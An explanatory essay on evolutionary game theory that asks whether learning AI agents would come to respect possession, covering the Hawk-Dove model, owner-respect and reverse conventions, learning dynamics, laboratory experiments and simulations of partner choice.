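# Would AI agents that learn come to respect possession?

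## What is a possession convention, and what does it assume?

A possession convention is a rule that settles a contest over a resource by who already holds it. In the familiar version the holder defends the resource and the newcomer gives way, and neither pays for a fight. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, collected reports of an advantage for the first arrival in animals from sea urchins to mammals. Since the 1970s biologists have explained the pattern with evolutionary game theory, the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the payoff to each depends on what the others do. The explanation requires no law and no agreement, and the animals need not think about what they are doing. In the words of the British biologist John Maynard Smith, who did most to develop it, "natural selection replaces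 reason"; the phrase comes from his short retrospective, Maynard Smith (1989), *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*

An explanation that does not require reasoning might also apply to artificial agents, which are programs that pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions and often adjust their behaviour based on results. Such agents can compete for processor time, files, or territory in a simulated world. Whether they would come to respect possession depends on how closely their situation matches the one the biologists modelled.

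Possession here means control of a thing. Property is a right that a third party, such as a court, upholds, and the model contains no third party.

### The Hawk-Dove game

The standard model has two contestants, one prize and two actions, Hawk and Dove. A contestant that plays Hawk fights until it wins or is injured. One that plays Dove gives way to a Hawk and shares the prize with another Dove. V is the value of the prize, and C is the harm to the loser of a fight. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) gave the payoffs in essentially this form in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, using D instead of C.

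Two Hawks fight, and each has an even chance of winning V or losing C, which comes to (V − C)/2 on average. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes the whole prize, V, and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves get V/2 each, either by dividing the prize or because each has an even chance of ending up with it. With V = 2 and C = 6 the payoffs are these:

| Payoff to the contestant playing | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
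|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (V − C)/2 = −2 | V = 2 |
| Dove | 0 | V/2 = 1 |

The best action depends on what the other agents play. Playing Hawk earns more than playing Dove against a Dove (2 rather than 1) but less against a Hawk (−2 rather than 0). Suppose that a share p of the population plays Hawk. A Hawk then earns −2p + 2(1 − p) on average and a Dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, and in general at p = V/C. Hawks do better than Doves and increase when p is below this value, and they do worse and decline when it is above. This is the mixed equilibrium, and the payoffs are the same whether a third of the agents always play Hawk or every agent plays Hawk a third of the time.

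At the mixed equilibrium, each agent earns 2/3 on average. *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021) gives the general formula, (1 − V/C)(V/2). If nobody fought, the average would be 1. Two Hawks meet in one of every nine contests, and the resulting injuries lower the average by a third.

Maynard Smith and the American theorist George Price introduced the test for whether such a state will last in 1973. (The paper in which they did so is often credited with the Hawk-Dove game too, though Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, note that strictly speaking it studied a different model.) A strategy is evolutionarily stable if no rare alternative can displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Write E(S, T) for the payoff to strategy S against strategy T. Then S is stable if, for every alternative T, one of two conditions holds:

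- E(S, S) > E(T, S), so that the newcomer does worse against the established strategy than the established strategy does against itself; or
- E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T), so that the newcomer ties at first but loses ground once its users begin to meet each other.

The mixed equilibrium is evolutionarily stable. Hawks and Doves both earn 2/3 against it, the same as it earns against itself, but it does better against each of them than they do against their own type. It earns −2/3 against a Hawk, compared with −2 for another Hawk, and 4/3 against a Dove, compared with 1 for another Dove.

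### Adding an owner and an intruder

Suppose one contestant in each pair is the owner, already in possession, and the other is the intruder. Each agent holds each role half the time and knows which role it has. A role-conditioned strategy prescribes an action for each role, which gives four possibilities: always Hawk, always Dove, Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder, and Dove as owner and Hawk as intruder. The third, fighting as owner and yielding as intruder, is the owner-respect convention. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, calls it Bourgeois, as does most of the literature. The fourth, yielding as owner and fighting as intruder, is the reverse convention, which others call anti-Bourgeois or paradoxical.

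In a population where everyone follows owner-respect, each member wins 2 without a fight as owner and gets 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. A Dove there gets 1 as owner, because the intruder also plays Dove and they share the 2, and gets 0 as intruder, for an average of 0.5. A Hawk gets 2 as owner but −2 as intruder, because it has to fight the owner, for an average of 0. The payoff table in Kohli and Haslam (2017), *An Analysis of the Replicator Dynamics for an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game*, covers all four strategies and gives the same figures when V = 2 and C = 6.

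| Strategy | As owner, among owner-respecters | As intruder, among owner-respecters | Average among owner-respecters | Average among followers of the reverse convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner-respect | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Always Dove | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always Hawk | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |

Owner-respect is stable because no other strategy earns as much against it as it earns against itself. It also displaces the mixed equilibrium, which was stable only while agents couldn't tell the roles apart. In a population that plays Hawk a third of the time regardless of role, a rare owner-respecter earns 2/3, the same as everyone else. But once owner-respecters begin to meet each other, they gain an advantage, because they earn 1 in those encounters while an agent that ignores roles earns only 1/3 against them.

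Owner-respect is fair if agents take equal turns as owner and intruder, but it is stable even if they don't. Against an owner who will fight, an intruder gets 0 by yielding and −2 by fighting, however often it has been the intruder before. Even an agent that never owned anything, and so always earned 0, would still do best by yielding.

The last column of the table shows that the reverse convention is stable for the same reason. Owners hand over the resource, intruders take it, nobody fights, and everyone averages 1. An owner-respecter in that population fights whenever it is the owner and averages −0.5. Kohli and Haslam confirmed the symmetry with replicator dynamics, a set of equations under which a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Both conventions are stable whenever the prize has positive value and C exceeds V.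 In the worked example, a few players using another strategy in a population that follows either convention would die out at a rate equal to the gap between their payoff and the average of 1. That rate is 0.5 for Doves, 1 for Hawks, and 1.5 for followers of the opposite convention.

When a population is divided equally between the two conventions, each agent earns 1 when it meets an agent with the same convention and −0.5 when it meets one with the other. The average is 0.25, well below the 2/3 that agents earn when they ignore possession. Any majority tends to grow, because its members meet each other more often. The model therefore predicts that a convention will form, but not which one. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes the reverse convention as almost nonexistent in nature and finds no satisfactory reason for its absence in the symmetrical game, unless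 the modeller adds some difference between owners and intruders.

Maynard Smith and Parker recount that Maynard Smith had already found the same pair of solutions in 1974 for the war of attrition, a contest without injuries in which whoever waits longer wins and both sides lose the time they spend waiting. This version may be closer to what software agents face, since two programs that keep retrying for the same resource lose only time. Without roles, the stable strategy is to give up at a random moment, with an average wait worth V. The expected payoff is then zero, because on average the waiting uses up the whole value of the prize. With roles, it is stable to outlast any reasonable opponent in one role and leave at once in the other, and each agent averages V/2.

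### Why possession can work as a mere label

Ownership in this model is what Maynard Smith and Parker call an uncorrelated asymmetry, a difference between the contestants that affects neither their payoffs nor their strength. The arithmetic would be the same for any other such difference, provided both sides could see it. Kokko and colleagues give the example of a rule under which whoever is facing the sun plays Dove. Maynard Smith compared the arrangement to animals tossing a coin.

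Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that a perfectly uncorrelated asymmetry exists anywhere. An owner usually knows the ground better or has more to lose. They argued that if a difference with no effect on value or strength can settle contests, then small effects on either need not be the reason some contests end peacefully.

In two cases from the field, males deferred to the one that came first. Males of the swallowtail butterfly *Papilio zelicaon* hold hilltops in California, and a male that arrives at an occupied hilltop retreats after a brief challenge. An experimenter named Gilbert let two males occupy the same hilltop on alternate days, keeping each in the dark in between, so that both had experience as the occupant. When he released them together after two weeks, they had a long, damaging fight. The primatologist Hans Kummer gave one male hamadryas baboon fifteen minutes to bond with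 a female while a second male looked on. The second male then avoided conflict with the first. When Kummer swapped their roles with another female, the first male left her to the second.

Later evidence supports the theory less well. In an early experiment on the speckled wood butterfly, a male that had just moved into a patch of sunlight always beat the previous holder, as a pure convention would predict. But Leimar and McNamara report that in later work, previous holders typically won their patches back, and males that had recently met females near the patch persisted for longer. They conclude that owners tend to win because they are stronger or value the prize more. Maynard Smith had already replied to similar findings that a difference in value usually does not matter, because ownership would have settled the contest without it. This is true of the model, but it does not show that animals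 settle contests by ownership alone.

The evidence from animals thus gives only limited support to the idea that possession can settle a contest merely by marking one side as the owner. The idea is easier to test on artificial agents, because an experimenter can give both sides of a simulated contest the same strength and the same stake, which a field biologist cannot do.

### Conventions and imposed rules

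Agents may leave each other's resources alone because their designers imposed a rule, rather than because they follow a convention. For example, when one program has locked a file, the operating system can refuse access to a second program, which removes its option to fight. Designers could also penalize taking what another agent holds, which changes the payoffs, or instruct each agent to respect other agents' files.

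In the Hawk-Dove game, a convention holds without any change to the payoffs. Intruders yield because they do better by yielding to owners who fight, and owners fight because intruders yield. For example, two agents sharing an unlocked folder would have such a convention if, after several rounds of ruined work, each had come to avoid files the other was editing. One can tell a convention from an imposed rule by removing the lock, penalty or instruction and seeing whether the behaviour continues. The distinction is not always sharp, because a rule that designers impose on all agents at once may become self-enforcing. Once every agent follows it, none gains by being the only one to break it.

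### Three kinds of learning agent

"AI agent" covers systems that learn in very different ways, and the evidence on one kind may say little about another.

Simple payoff learners are the closest to the biologists' animals. Such an agent estimates the payoff of each action in each role, and after every contest it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the payoff it has just received: new estimate = old estimate + a × (payoff − old estimate), where a is a small number that sets the speed of learning. It mostly chooses the action with the higher estimate. In a population that already respects ownership, its estimates would settle near 2 for Hawk and 1 for Dove as owner, and near −2 for Hawk and 0 for Dove as intruder, so it would follow the convention too. It is harder to predict whether a population of such learners would develop the convention from scratch, because all of them are changing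 at once. These agents are myopic, meaning that they adjust to past payoffs without considering how their own actions change what others learn.

A deep reinforcement learner also learns from reward by trial and error, but it uses a neural network to turn observations into actions. It may observe only the pixels or coordinates of a simulated world and control only small movements. Because no input is labeled "owner" and no action is labeled "Hawk", it has to learn to distinguish possession from everything else it observes, and to fight or yield through a series of actions over many steps.

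Language-model agents are large language models that act through software tools or play games described in words. These models are trained to predict text and then trained further to be useful. Before their first contest, they have been trained on a great deal of human writing about owners, thieves and queues. While they work, many of them learn from payoffs only through what stays in the text in front of them. If they respect possession, they may have picked up the habit from that human writing, rather than developing it among themselves or following a rule that a designer chose.

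### What the model takes for granted

Maynard Smith and Parker point out that a claim of evolutionary stability holds only for a specified set of alternatives. For example, the 1973 paper found that a strategy of retaliation was stable, but critics then showed that a mixture of Hawks and "Bullies", which attack but flee from anyone who fights back, was stable in the same game. Owner-respect beats the three other strategies in the table above, but the table leaves out strategies available to an agent that can bargain, threaten or offer payment.

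Apart from the list of strategies, the standard result relies on six assumptions, and artificial agents could break any of them.

- The population is large and its members are anonymous. Maynard Smith and Parker set aside territorial neighbours and dominance hierarchies, because behaviour there probably depends on earlier meetings with the same opponent. AI agents may deal with the same few counterparts every day and keep records of them, or may all be copies of one model.
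- Contests of the same kind recur, often enough for a difference in average payoff to stand out from luck. An AI agent in service may meet a particular kind of contest only once, or may have stopped learning before it meets any.
- Losing a fight costs more than the prize is worth. If V exceeded C, two Hawks would each expect a gain and an intruder would have no reason to yield. Software has no body to injure, and a failed attempt to seize a resource may cost it very little. Kokko and colleagues object, besides, to treating V and C as fixed numbers in the first place, since frequent fighting lowers the value of holding a territory that others will soon challenge.
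- Both sides can see who is in possession. Maynard Smith's version has them know it for certain, and he and Parker expected fights where the cue is hard to read, because each contestant may conclude that the cue favours it. A digital resource may carry no sign of its holder, and two agents may each have a working copy.
- Neither contestant is the better fighter. Where one is, and injury is serious enough, Maynard Smith and Parker show that strength can itself become the cue, with the weaker side retreating. An AI agent with more computing power or wider permissions than its rivals could expect to win most of the fights it started.
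- Behaviour changes through selection or simple learning, with successful strategies spreading and unsuccessful ones dying out. Some AI agents can reason about an opponent before the first contest, and a forward-looking one, which considers how its present actions will change others' later behaviour, might accept a few costly fights in order to teach its rivals to yield.

Even among agents that do no reasoning, the outcome depends on how they learn. *Pairwise interact-and-imitate dynamics* analyses agents that meet in pairs and copy a partner who did better in that meeting. In the Hawk-Dove game without roles, a Hawk always does better than the Dove it has just met, so Doves keep turning into Hawks. The only stable state is a population of all Hawks, each of which would earn −2 in the worked example. With the same payoffs, Hawks settle at one third of the population when strategies spread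 according to their average success.

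## Do trial-and-error learners settle on conventions by role?

Agents in the two copying models above ignore who holds the prize. A learner that knows its role can come to fight as owner and yield as intruder, or the other way round. Whether it does depends largely on how much experience it uses for each change in its behaviour.

### Learning separately in each role

Let x be the probability that an owner plays Hawk, and y the probability that an intruder does. An owner that plays Hawk earns y(V − C)/2 + (1 − y)V on average, and one that plays Dove earns (1 − y)V/2. Hawk's advantage for an owner is therefore (V − Cy)/2. The same steps give (V − Cx)/2 for an intruder.

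Under replicator dynamics, an action spreads at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff in that role. Since a share x of owners already play Hawk, a Hawk beats the owners' average by (1 − x) times Hawk's advantage. Multiplying by x gives the change in x, and the intruders' equation has the same form:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(V − Cy)/2

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(V − Cx)/2

With V = 2 and C = 6, these become x(1 − x)(1 − 3y) and y(1 − y)(1 − 3x). Both are zero at the mixed equilibrium, x = y = 1/3. If x = 1/3 + u and y = 1/3 + w, with u and w small, then u changes at a rate of about −(2/3)w and w at about −(2/3)u. The sum u + w therefore shrinks, while the difference u − w grows, both at a rate of 2/3. This makes the equilibrium a saddle, a point that attracts along one direction and repels along another. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, give the general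 rate, (V/2)(1 − V/C), and show that the point is a saddle whenever C exceeds V.

If x and y start out equal, they obey the same equation, so they stay equal and the population goes to the mixed equilibrium. If they start out unequal, the gap between their log odds widens. The log odds that an owner fights, ln(x/(1 − x)), grow at 1 − 3y, and the log odds that an intruder fights grow at 1 − 3x. The difference therefore grows at 3(x − y), which is positive whenever owners are more aggressive, and no path can cross the line x = y. Every mixed start with x above y ends at the owner-respect convention (x = 1, y = 0), and every one with x below y ends at the reverse.

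If x starts at 0.5 and y at 0.4, Hawk is initially the worse choice in both roles, so both probabilities fall, x at a rate of 0.05 and y at 0.12. Intruders back down faster because they face more aggressive opponents. x reaches its lowest value, about 0.485, when y has dropped to 1/3. Once y is below 1/3, Hawk is the better choice for owners, so x climbs while y keeps falling. The ratio x(1 − x)² / [y(1 − y)²] stays at its starting value of 0.868, which determines the rest of the path. When x reaches 0.8, y has fallen to 0.04, and about 3% of contests end in a fight, compared with 20% at the start.

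In these equations, an agent can change what it does as owner without changing what it does as intruder. Selection among whole strategies, such as the four in the earlier table, moves a population away from the mixed equilibrium more slowly. For a population of one-third constant Hawks and two-thirds constant Doves, Kohli and Haslam find that two of the three rates at which small disturbances grow or shrink are zero. Owner-respecters gain an advantage there only when they meet one another, so while they are rare, their growth rate is proportional to the square of their number. Learners with separate estimates for each role don't have this delay.

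### Rules that follow the better payoff

The replicator equations are one of many learning rules. Economists call a rule monotone if, in each role, the share playing Hawk rises exactly when Hawk currently has a higher payoff than Dove. Oprea and colleagues prove that every monotone rule reaches one of the two pure conventions from almost every starting point, as long as adjustment does not stall while the payoffs still differ.

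Their proof divides the possible states into four regions by the lines x = V/C and y = V/C. Where x is above V/C and y is below it, owners gain by fighting and intruders lose by it, so x rises and y falls. The population therefore stays in that region and moves to owner-respect. Where x is below V/C and y is above it, the population reaches the reverse convention in the same way. In the other two regions, x and y rise together or fall together until one of them crosses its line and the population enters one of the first two regions. The only exceptions are the paths that run exactly into the mixed point.

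The line x = y separates the starting points that lead to one convention from those that lead to the other only if both roles learn in the same way. In the example above, if owners revised their behaviour ten times as fast as intruders, x would fall to 1/3 before y did, and the population would end at the reverse convention.

### Tests with people

Oprea and colleagues tested the prediction on 94 undergraduates in eight sessions. The prize was worth 12 and the loser's cost was 18. Everyone also received 3, so under a convention the fighting side earned 15 and the yielding side 3. Subjects could switch between Hawk and Dove at any time during each two-minute period. The screen showed the payoff table, the current share of opponents playing Hawk, and the running earnings of the subject and the opponents. In ten periods each subject played against everyone else in the session, and in the other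 ten only against the other half. The experimenters did not tell subjects which arrangement applied. The table gives the levels they estimated for the end of a period.

| | Everyone plays everyone | Two halves play each other |
|---|---|---|
| Share playing Hawk | 69% | 58% |
| Gap in Hawk play between the halves | 23 points | 60 points |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |

When everyone played everyone, the share of Hawks was close to the predicted V/C of 67%, and the gap between the halves was about what chance would produce. When the halves faced each other, one became mostly Hawks and the other mostly Doves, though on average one person in the hawkish half and between one and two in the dovish half still played the other action. The outcome also depended on the random actions that the software assigned everyone at the start of each period. When those actions put the halves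 in the region leading to the previous period's split, that split returned in 17 of 19 cases, compared with 9 of 20 when they put the halves in the opposite region.

Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, varied how much of a subject's payoff came from contests with the other group rather than with the subject's own. Their 144 subjects played with the same payoffs, in sessions with two groups of twelve. When the other group supplied 40% of the payoff or less, the shares of Hawks in the two groups never differed by more than 13 percentage points. At 60%, the groups split clearly in some sessions but hardly in others. At 80%, the difference ranged from 45 to 95 points, and at 100% it averaged 93. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021) tested 48 variants of such games and again largely confirmed the theory,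 but found systematic deviations.

In both Hawk–Dove experiments, each person stayed on one side for a whole period, so the results show that two sides can split into Hawks and Doves, but not that one person would learn opposite habits for alternating roles. The subjects also had unusually good information, because the interfaces showed what each action would pay against the whole opposing population. *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* (Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) describes this as favourable to monotone learning, in which people move towards the better-paying action. It notes that even with such a display, between 10% and 20% of the subjects in Stephenson's 2019 experiment on attackers and defenders switched from a better strategy to a worse one.

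### When learners judge from small samples

Arigapudi and colleagues model agents who know about only a few past contests. Agents in each role leave from time to time, and each newcomer chooses one action based on a small sample and then keeps it. Under action sampling, the newcomer knows the payoffs and observes the actions of k opponents. It plays Hawk if the share of Hawks among them is below V/C. Under payoff sampling, it sees the payoffs from k contests in which an agent in its role played Hawk and k in which an agent in its role played Dove. It adopts the action with the higher average payoff, or Dove if the averages are equal. The value of k may differ from one agent to the next.

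Neither rule is monotone, because a small sample can make the worse action look better. Suppose V = 2, C = 6 and owner-respect prevails, except that 1% of intruders fight. An owner's average payoff is then 1.96 from Hawk and 0.99 from Dove. A newcomer that samples three contests for each action has about a 3% chance of finding one fighting intruder in its Hawk sample. If we count a fight at its average payoff of −2, Hawk's average in that sample is (2 + 2 − 2)/3 = 2/3. If all the intruders in its Dove sample yielded, Dove's average is 1. The newcomer then settles on Dove, although Hawk's true average payoff is almost twice as high.

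Near a convention, the chance that a newcomer's sample of k actions contains one rare action is about k times that action's frequency. Samples with two rare actions are unlikely enough to ignore, so whether the convention survives depends on how newcomers respond to a single exception. Some new intruders fight after seeing an owner yield, and some new owners yield after seeing an intruder fight, so mistakes in each role make mistakes in the other more likely.

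Whether the conventions are stable depends on two sums, A and B, one for each role. Each sum adds up k times the share of agents with sample size k, counting only samples small enough for one exception to change the choice. If A × B is greater than 1, exceptions multiply and neither convention is stable. The population then moves from any starting state except the two conventions to a state in which each role has both Hawks and Doves. If A × B is less than 1, exceptions die out and both conventions are stable.

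For example, suppose agents use action sampling and V/C = 1/4 (say V = 2 and C = 8). A new owner that sees one Hawk among k intruders switches to Dove if k is at most four, since 1/k is then at least 1/4. A new intruder that sees one Dove among k owners switches to Hawk only if k is 1, because in a larger sample at least half of the owners still fight. If three-quarters of agents have a sample of one and the rest a sample of two, A is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 5/4, B is 3/4, and their product is 15/16, so the conventions hold. If the agents with samples of two had samples of three instead, A would rise to 3/2 and the product to 9/8, and the conventions would collapse. The larger sample gives those agents more chances to see an exception, but is still too small for them to discount it.

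In the state that replaces the conventions, about 45% of each side play Hawk and one contest in five ends in a fight. The average payoff is about 0.18, compared with 1 under a convention.

For action sampling in general, B is the share of agents with a sample of one, and A includes samples up to a limit, which is the larger of C/V and C/(C − V). Which role has which sum depends on the convention and on whether V/C is below or above one half. The conventions break down only if V/C is some way from one half, many agents have a sample of one, and enough of the others have larger samples that are still below the limit. When V/C is close to one half, the limit is barely above two, and the product of A and B can't exceed 1 whatever the mixture of samples.

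Payoff sampling is less favourable to conventions. When V/C is below 1/3, B is the same as before, but A includes samples up to 1 + C/V. When V/C is 1/3 or more, B also includes samples of two, and the limit for A is the larger of 3 and (C + V)/(C − V). The paper states these conditions for values that produce no exact ties.

Frequent conflict can also persist where the conventions are stable, if the population starts far enough from them. Under action sampling this requires agents with different sample sizes, because Arigapudi and colleagues prove that if all agents have the same sample size of two or more, they reach a convention from almost every start. They also give an example with V/C = 0.95, in which 30% of agents sample two opponents and 70% sample fifty. About 88% of starts then lead to a state in which the two roles behave alike, with roughly 81% of each playing Hawk, so almost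 two in three contests are fights. The agents that sample fifty play Hawk because they see fewer than 95% of their opponents doing so, and a small change in the opponents' behaviour does not take that share past 95%. Only the agents that sample two respond to such a change, and there are too few of them to make the two roles behave differently.

Under payoff sampling, agents with the same sample size can also remain stuck this way if V/C is high and the sample is smaller than twenty. In a numerical survey of 360 combinations of V/C and sample sizes, action sampling led to the pure conventions in 90% of cases and payoff sampling in about half. Simulations of ten of these combinations with 1,000 agents gave similar results.

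All of this depends on agents never combining their experiences. They base each choice on one new sample, and nothing they learn later corrects it. Arigapudi and colleagues suggest a laboratory test in which subjects see only their own opponent's behaviour, and expect conflict to persist when V/C is high.

### Which case do AI learners resemble?

Q-learning, a standard method for trial-and-error learning, extends the simple payoff learner described earlier by counting future payoffs as well. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, give its usual form. The learner keeps a table with an estimate for each action in each situation, and after acting it moves the relevant estimate a fraction α of the way towards

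payoff + γ × (best estimate in the next situation)

where α is the learning rate and γ is the weight on future payoffs. If each contest is against a stranger and the action has no effect on what comes next, the future term is the same for Hawk and Dove and drops out of the comparison. What remains is the simple payoff learner, with its role as the situation.

The learning rate affects the noise in an agent's estimates much as sample size affects the noise in an average. An estimate that moves by a fraction α towards each new payoff is as noisy as the average of (2 − α)/α separate payoffs. That is 199 payoffs with α = 0.01, 19 with α = 0.1, and only 3 with α = 0.5. Suppose V = 2 and C = 6, and an owner has only met intruders that play Dove, so its estimates are 2 for Hawk and 1 for Dove. One fight, counted at its average payoff of −2, lowers the Hawk estimate to 2 − 4α, which is below the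 Dove estimate if α exceeds 1/4. If the owner loses the fight, its payoff is −6, and the Hawk estimate falls below the Dove estimate at any α above 1/8. The owner then plays Dove until it happens to try Hawk again, and any intruder that plays Hawk against it in the meantime learns that Hawk can succeed.

Unlike an agent in the sampling model, a Q-learner can recover, because it keeps trying both actions and revising both estimates. With a small learning rate α, it should hardly react to single exceptions and come close to the monotone case. With a large α, it behaves more like payoff sampling with small samples. An agent that bases its choices on a short written record of its last few contests, as a language model might, would be even closer to payoff sampling.

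Policy-gradient methods have no table of estimates. They adjust the probability of each action directly, in the direction that raises the expected payoff. Suppose that the owner's probability of Hawk is x = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is the number the method adjusts. The slope of the expected payoff with respect to θ is x(1 − x)(V − Cy)/2. Since x itself changes by x(1 − x) for each unit of θ, small steps along the slope give

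dx/dt = x²(1 − x)²(V − Cy)/2

This has the same sign as the replicator equation, and x and y again cannot cross. Ideal policy-gradient learners therefore end at the same convention as the replicator equations from any mixed start, although they slow down more as they approach it. Actual methods estimate the slope from samples. Averaging over a batch of a thousand contests brings the estimate near the true slope, and a small step size limits the effect of any single contest.

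Of the games Zheng and colleagues review, the minority game is the closest to Hawk-Dove in one respect, because players do better by doing what others do not. An odd number of players choose between two options, such as going to a bar or staying at home, and those in the minority win. In one study, Q-learners that knew the previous attendance reached the best possible coordination when they had a small learning rate and gave weight to future rewards. Most players settled into fixed preferences while one kept switching, which benefited everyone except that player. This resembles the uneven division of a convention. But in another study, a modified form of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, produced coordination with no such division. Each player's choices remained nearly random, and slight negative correlations between players kept attendance steady. So policy gradients do not always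 produce fixed roles, at least in a game with many players and no role to observe.

Games with explicit roles are a better guide to what role-conditioned learning can do. In studies of the trust game and of the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division of money and the other can refuse it, each Q-learner had two tables, one for each role. Pairs of ultimatum players with small learning rates and a high weight on the future often arrived at an even split. Responders gave up some immediate gain by refusing low offers, and proposers then raised their offers. The same two players met repeatedly and remembered the previous round, so the weight on the future affected what they learned. The myopic equations above do not cover such pairs and give no reason to expect an uneven convention between the two players.

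### Exploration and the role as an input

A learner has to try actions that currently look worse to find out whether they have improved. Many Q-learners do this by choosing at random in a fixed fraction ε of contests. At ε = 0.1, with two actions, a learner that follows owner-respect breaks the convention 5% of the time. Owners fight in 95% of contests and intruders in 5%, so just under 5% of contests end in a fight. With V/C = 1/3, the convention survives easily, because owners do better by fighting as long as fewer than a third of intruders fight. If V/C were 0.04, it would not survive, because intruders' random fighting alone would make yielding better for owners.

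Another common method makes the odds of playing Hawk equal to e^(D/T), where D is the estimated advantage of Hawk and T is a "temperature" that sets the amount of randomness. If the estimates are accurate and V = 2 and C = 6, a temperature of 0.5 produces an imperfect convention, with owners playing Hawk about 85% of the time and intruders about 4%. Above a temperature of roughly 0.73, the convention disappears and both roles play Hawk at the same rate. Benndorf and Martínez-Martínez (2017), in *Perturbed best response dynamics in a hawk dove game*, derived the milder form of this effect for people, in which the hawkish and dovish groups split less sharply, and found it in their data. Zheng and colleagues report a comparable pattern in the minority game. Their Q-learners got stuck in partial coordination at low temperatures, coordinated best at moderate ones, and did worse than players tossing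 coins at high ones.

None of these learners can develop a convention if it cannot tell its roles apart. If a deep reinforcement learner's policy network, the neural network that chooses its actions, receives the same input whether the agent is owner or intruder, it must play Hawk with the same probability in both roles. Then x always equals y, and under that restriction the mixed equilibrium is stable. With V = 2 and C = 6, such agents would go on fighting in one contest out of nine, however long they trained. Adding one input that marks the role removes the restriction. The network may hardly react to this input at first, but near the mixed equilibrium training makes even a tiny difference between x and y grow exponentially, and the difference keeps growing until a convention forms.

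An agent that always has the same role does not need its role as an input, because everything it learns comes from that role. The subjects in Santa Cruz split into Hawks and Doves without knowing there were two groups.

A network may also receive only an unreliable sign of its role, such as which agent is nearer to the resource. Suppose that each contestant independently reads its own role correctly with probability q. An agent that reads its role as owner then faces one that reads its role as intruder with probability q² + (1 − q)². The equations are the same as those of Benndorf and colleagues, with this probability in place of the weight on the other group. A pure convention is stable only if this probability exceeds both V/C and 1 − V/C. With V/C = 1/3, it has to exceed 2/3, so each agent must read its role correctly at least 79% of the time. With a weaker sign, the roles separate only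 partly. At 70% accuracy, agents that read their role as intruder always yield, while those that read it as owner fight about 79% of the time. Some fights remain because both contestants sometimes read their role as owner.

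## When a convention forms, does it favour the owner?

Learners that know their role usually reach one of the two conventions, but the learning equations don't favour owner-respect over its reverse. Swapping x and y leaves the equations unchanged, so every path to owner-respect has a mirror image that ends at the reverse. If both roles learn in the same way, the outcome depends only on which role starts out more aggressive.

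A small accident can decide which convention forms. In *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (2025), two deep reinforcement learners had to reach their targets without colliding. Each could take the shortest path or a longer one around the other. Although their positions were symmetrical, one learned to go straight and the other to give way, and their roles depended on which agent found its reward first. The task didn't involve possession, so the result concerns fixed roles for two agents, but similar early luck could also decide between the two possession conventions.

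Animals and people seem more inclined to favour the owner. The reverse convention, in which the owner yields, is so rare in nature that Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014), in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, consider the classical model biologically incomplete. When Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti had people play a Hawk-Dove game in the laboratory, possession led to respect for the owner and never to the reverse. But those people had presumably dealt with property all their lives, unlike learners that start from nothing.

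### Learning whom to visit

So far, agents have met at random. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulates agents that learn both how to act and whom to meet. In each round, every agent visits one other agent, and the two play a Hawk-Dove game. The host corresponds to the owner and the visitor to the intruder. An agent may host none, some or all of the others in a round.

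The agents learn by Roth-Erev reinforcement, a rule named after two economists. An agent keeps a weight for each option and tends to choose options in proportion to their weights. It has one pair of weights for Hawk and Dove as host, a separate pair for Hawk and Dove as visitor, and one weight for each agent it could visit. After an interaction, each relevant weight w changes to

new w = (1 − δ)w + π

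where π is the payoff if the agent chose that option and zero if it did not. The discount δ makes old experience fade. The probability of choosing an option is

(1 − ε) × (its weight / sum of the weights) + ε / (number of options)

so that with probability ε the agent picks at random. In the main runs with errors, δ and ε were both 0.01. All Hawk and Dove weights started at 1, and each run lasted a million rounds.

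Negative payoffs would not work with this rule, since they could push a weight below zero. Foley and colleagues set the payoff to 0 for a Hawk that meets a Hawk and to 1 for a Hawk that meets a Dove, with both of Dove's payoffs in between. The worked example with V = 2 and C = 6 fits this scale if we add 2 to every payoff and divide by 4:

| Payoff to a visitor playing | Host plays Hawk | Host plays Dove |
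|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 1 |
| Dove | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The change of scale does not affect whether Hawk or Dove is the better reply, but it means that an agent earns something every time it yields.

When agents chose their partners at random and the payoffs were the same for both roles, the runs divided evenly between owner-respect and the reverse convention. When agents also learned whom to visit, the reverse convention was by far the most common outcome across almost the whole range of possible payoffs. The pattern was the same in populations from 20 to 2,000. Starting the agents with random instead of equal weights made the reverse convention even more common, while slower learning about partners made it somewhat less common. *Avoiding the bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021) also found an even split with random partners and mostly the reverse convention with partner choice. When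 fighting strength mattered enough, partner choice always led to the reverse convention.

### Why partner choice favours the reverse

In the table above, a visitor earns more from a host that plays Dove, whatever the visitor does. Suppose there are 20 agents, and a visitor plays Hawk against a host that plays Dove. The visitor's payoff of 1 raises its chance of visiting the same host in the next round from about 5% to about 10%. The payoff also makes it more likely to play Hawk as a visitor. If the host had played Hawk, the visitor would have earned 0, and its probabilities would not have changed.

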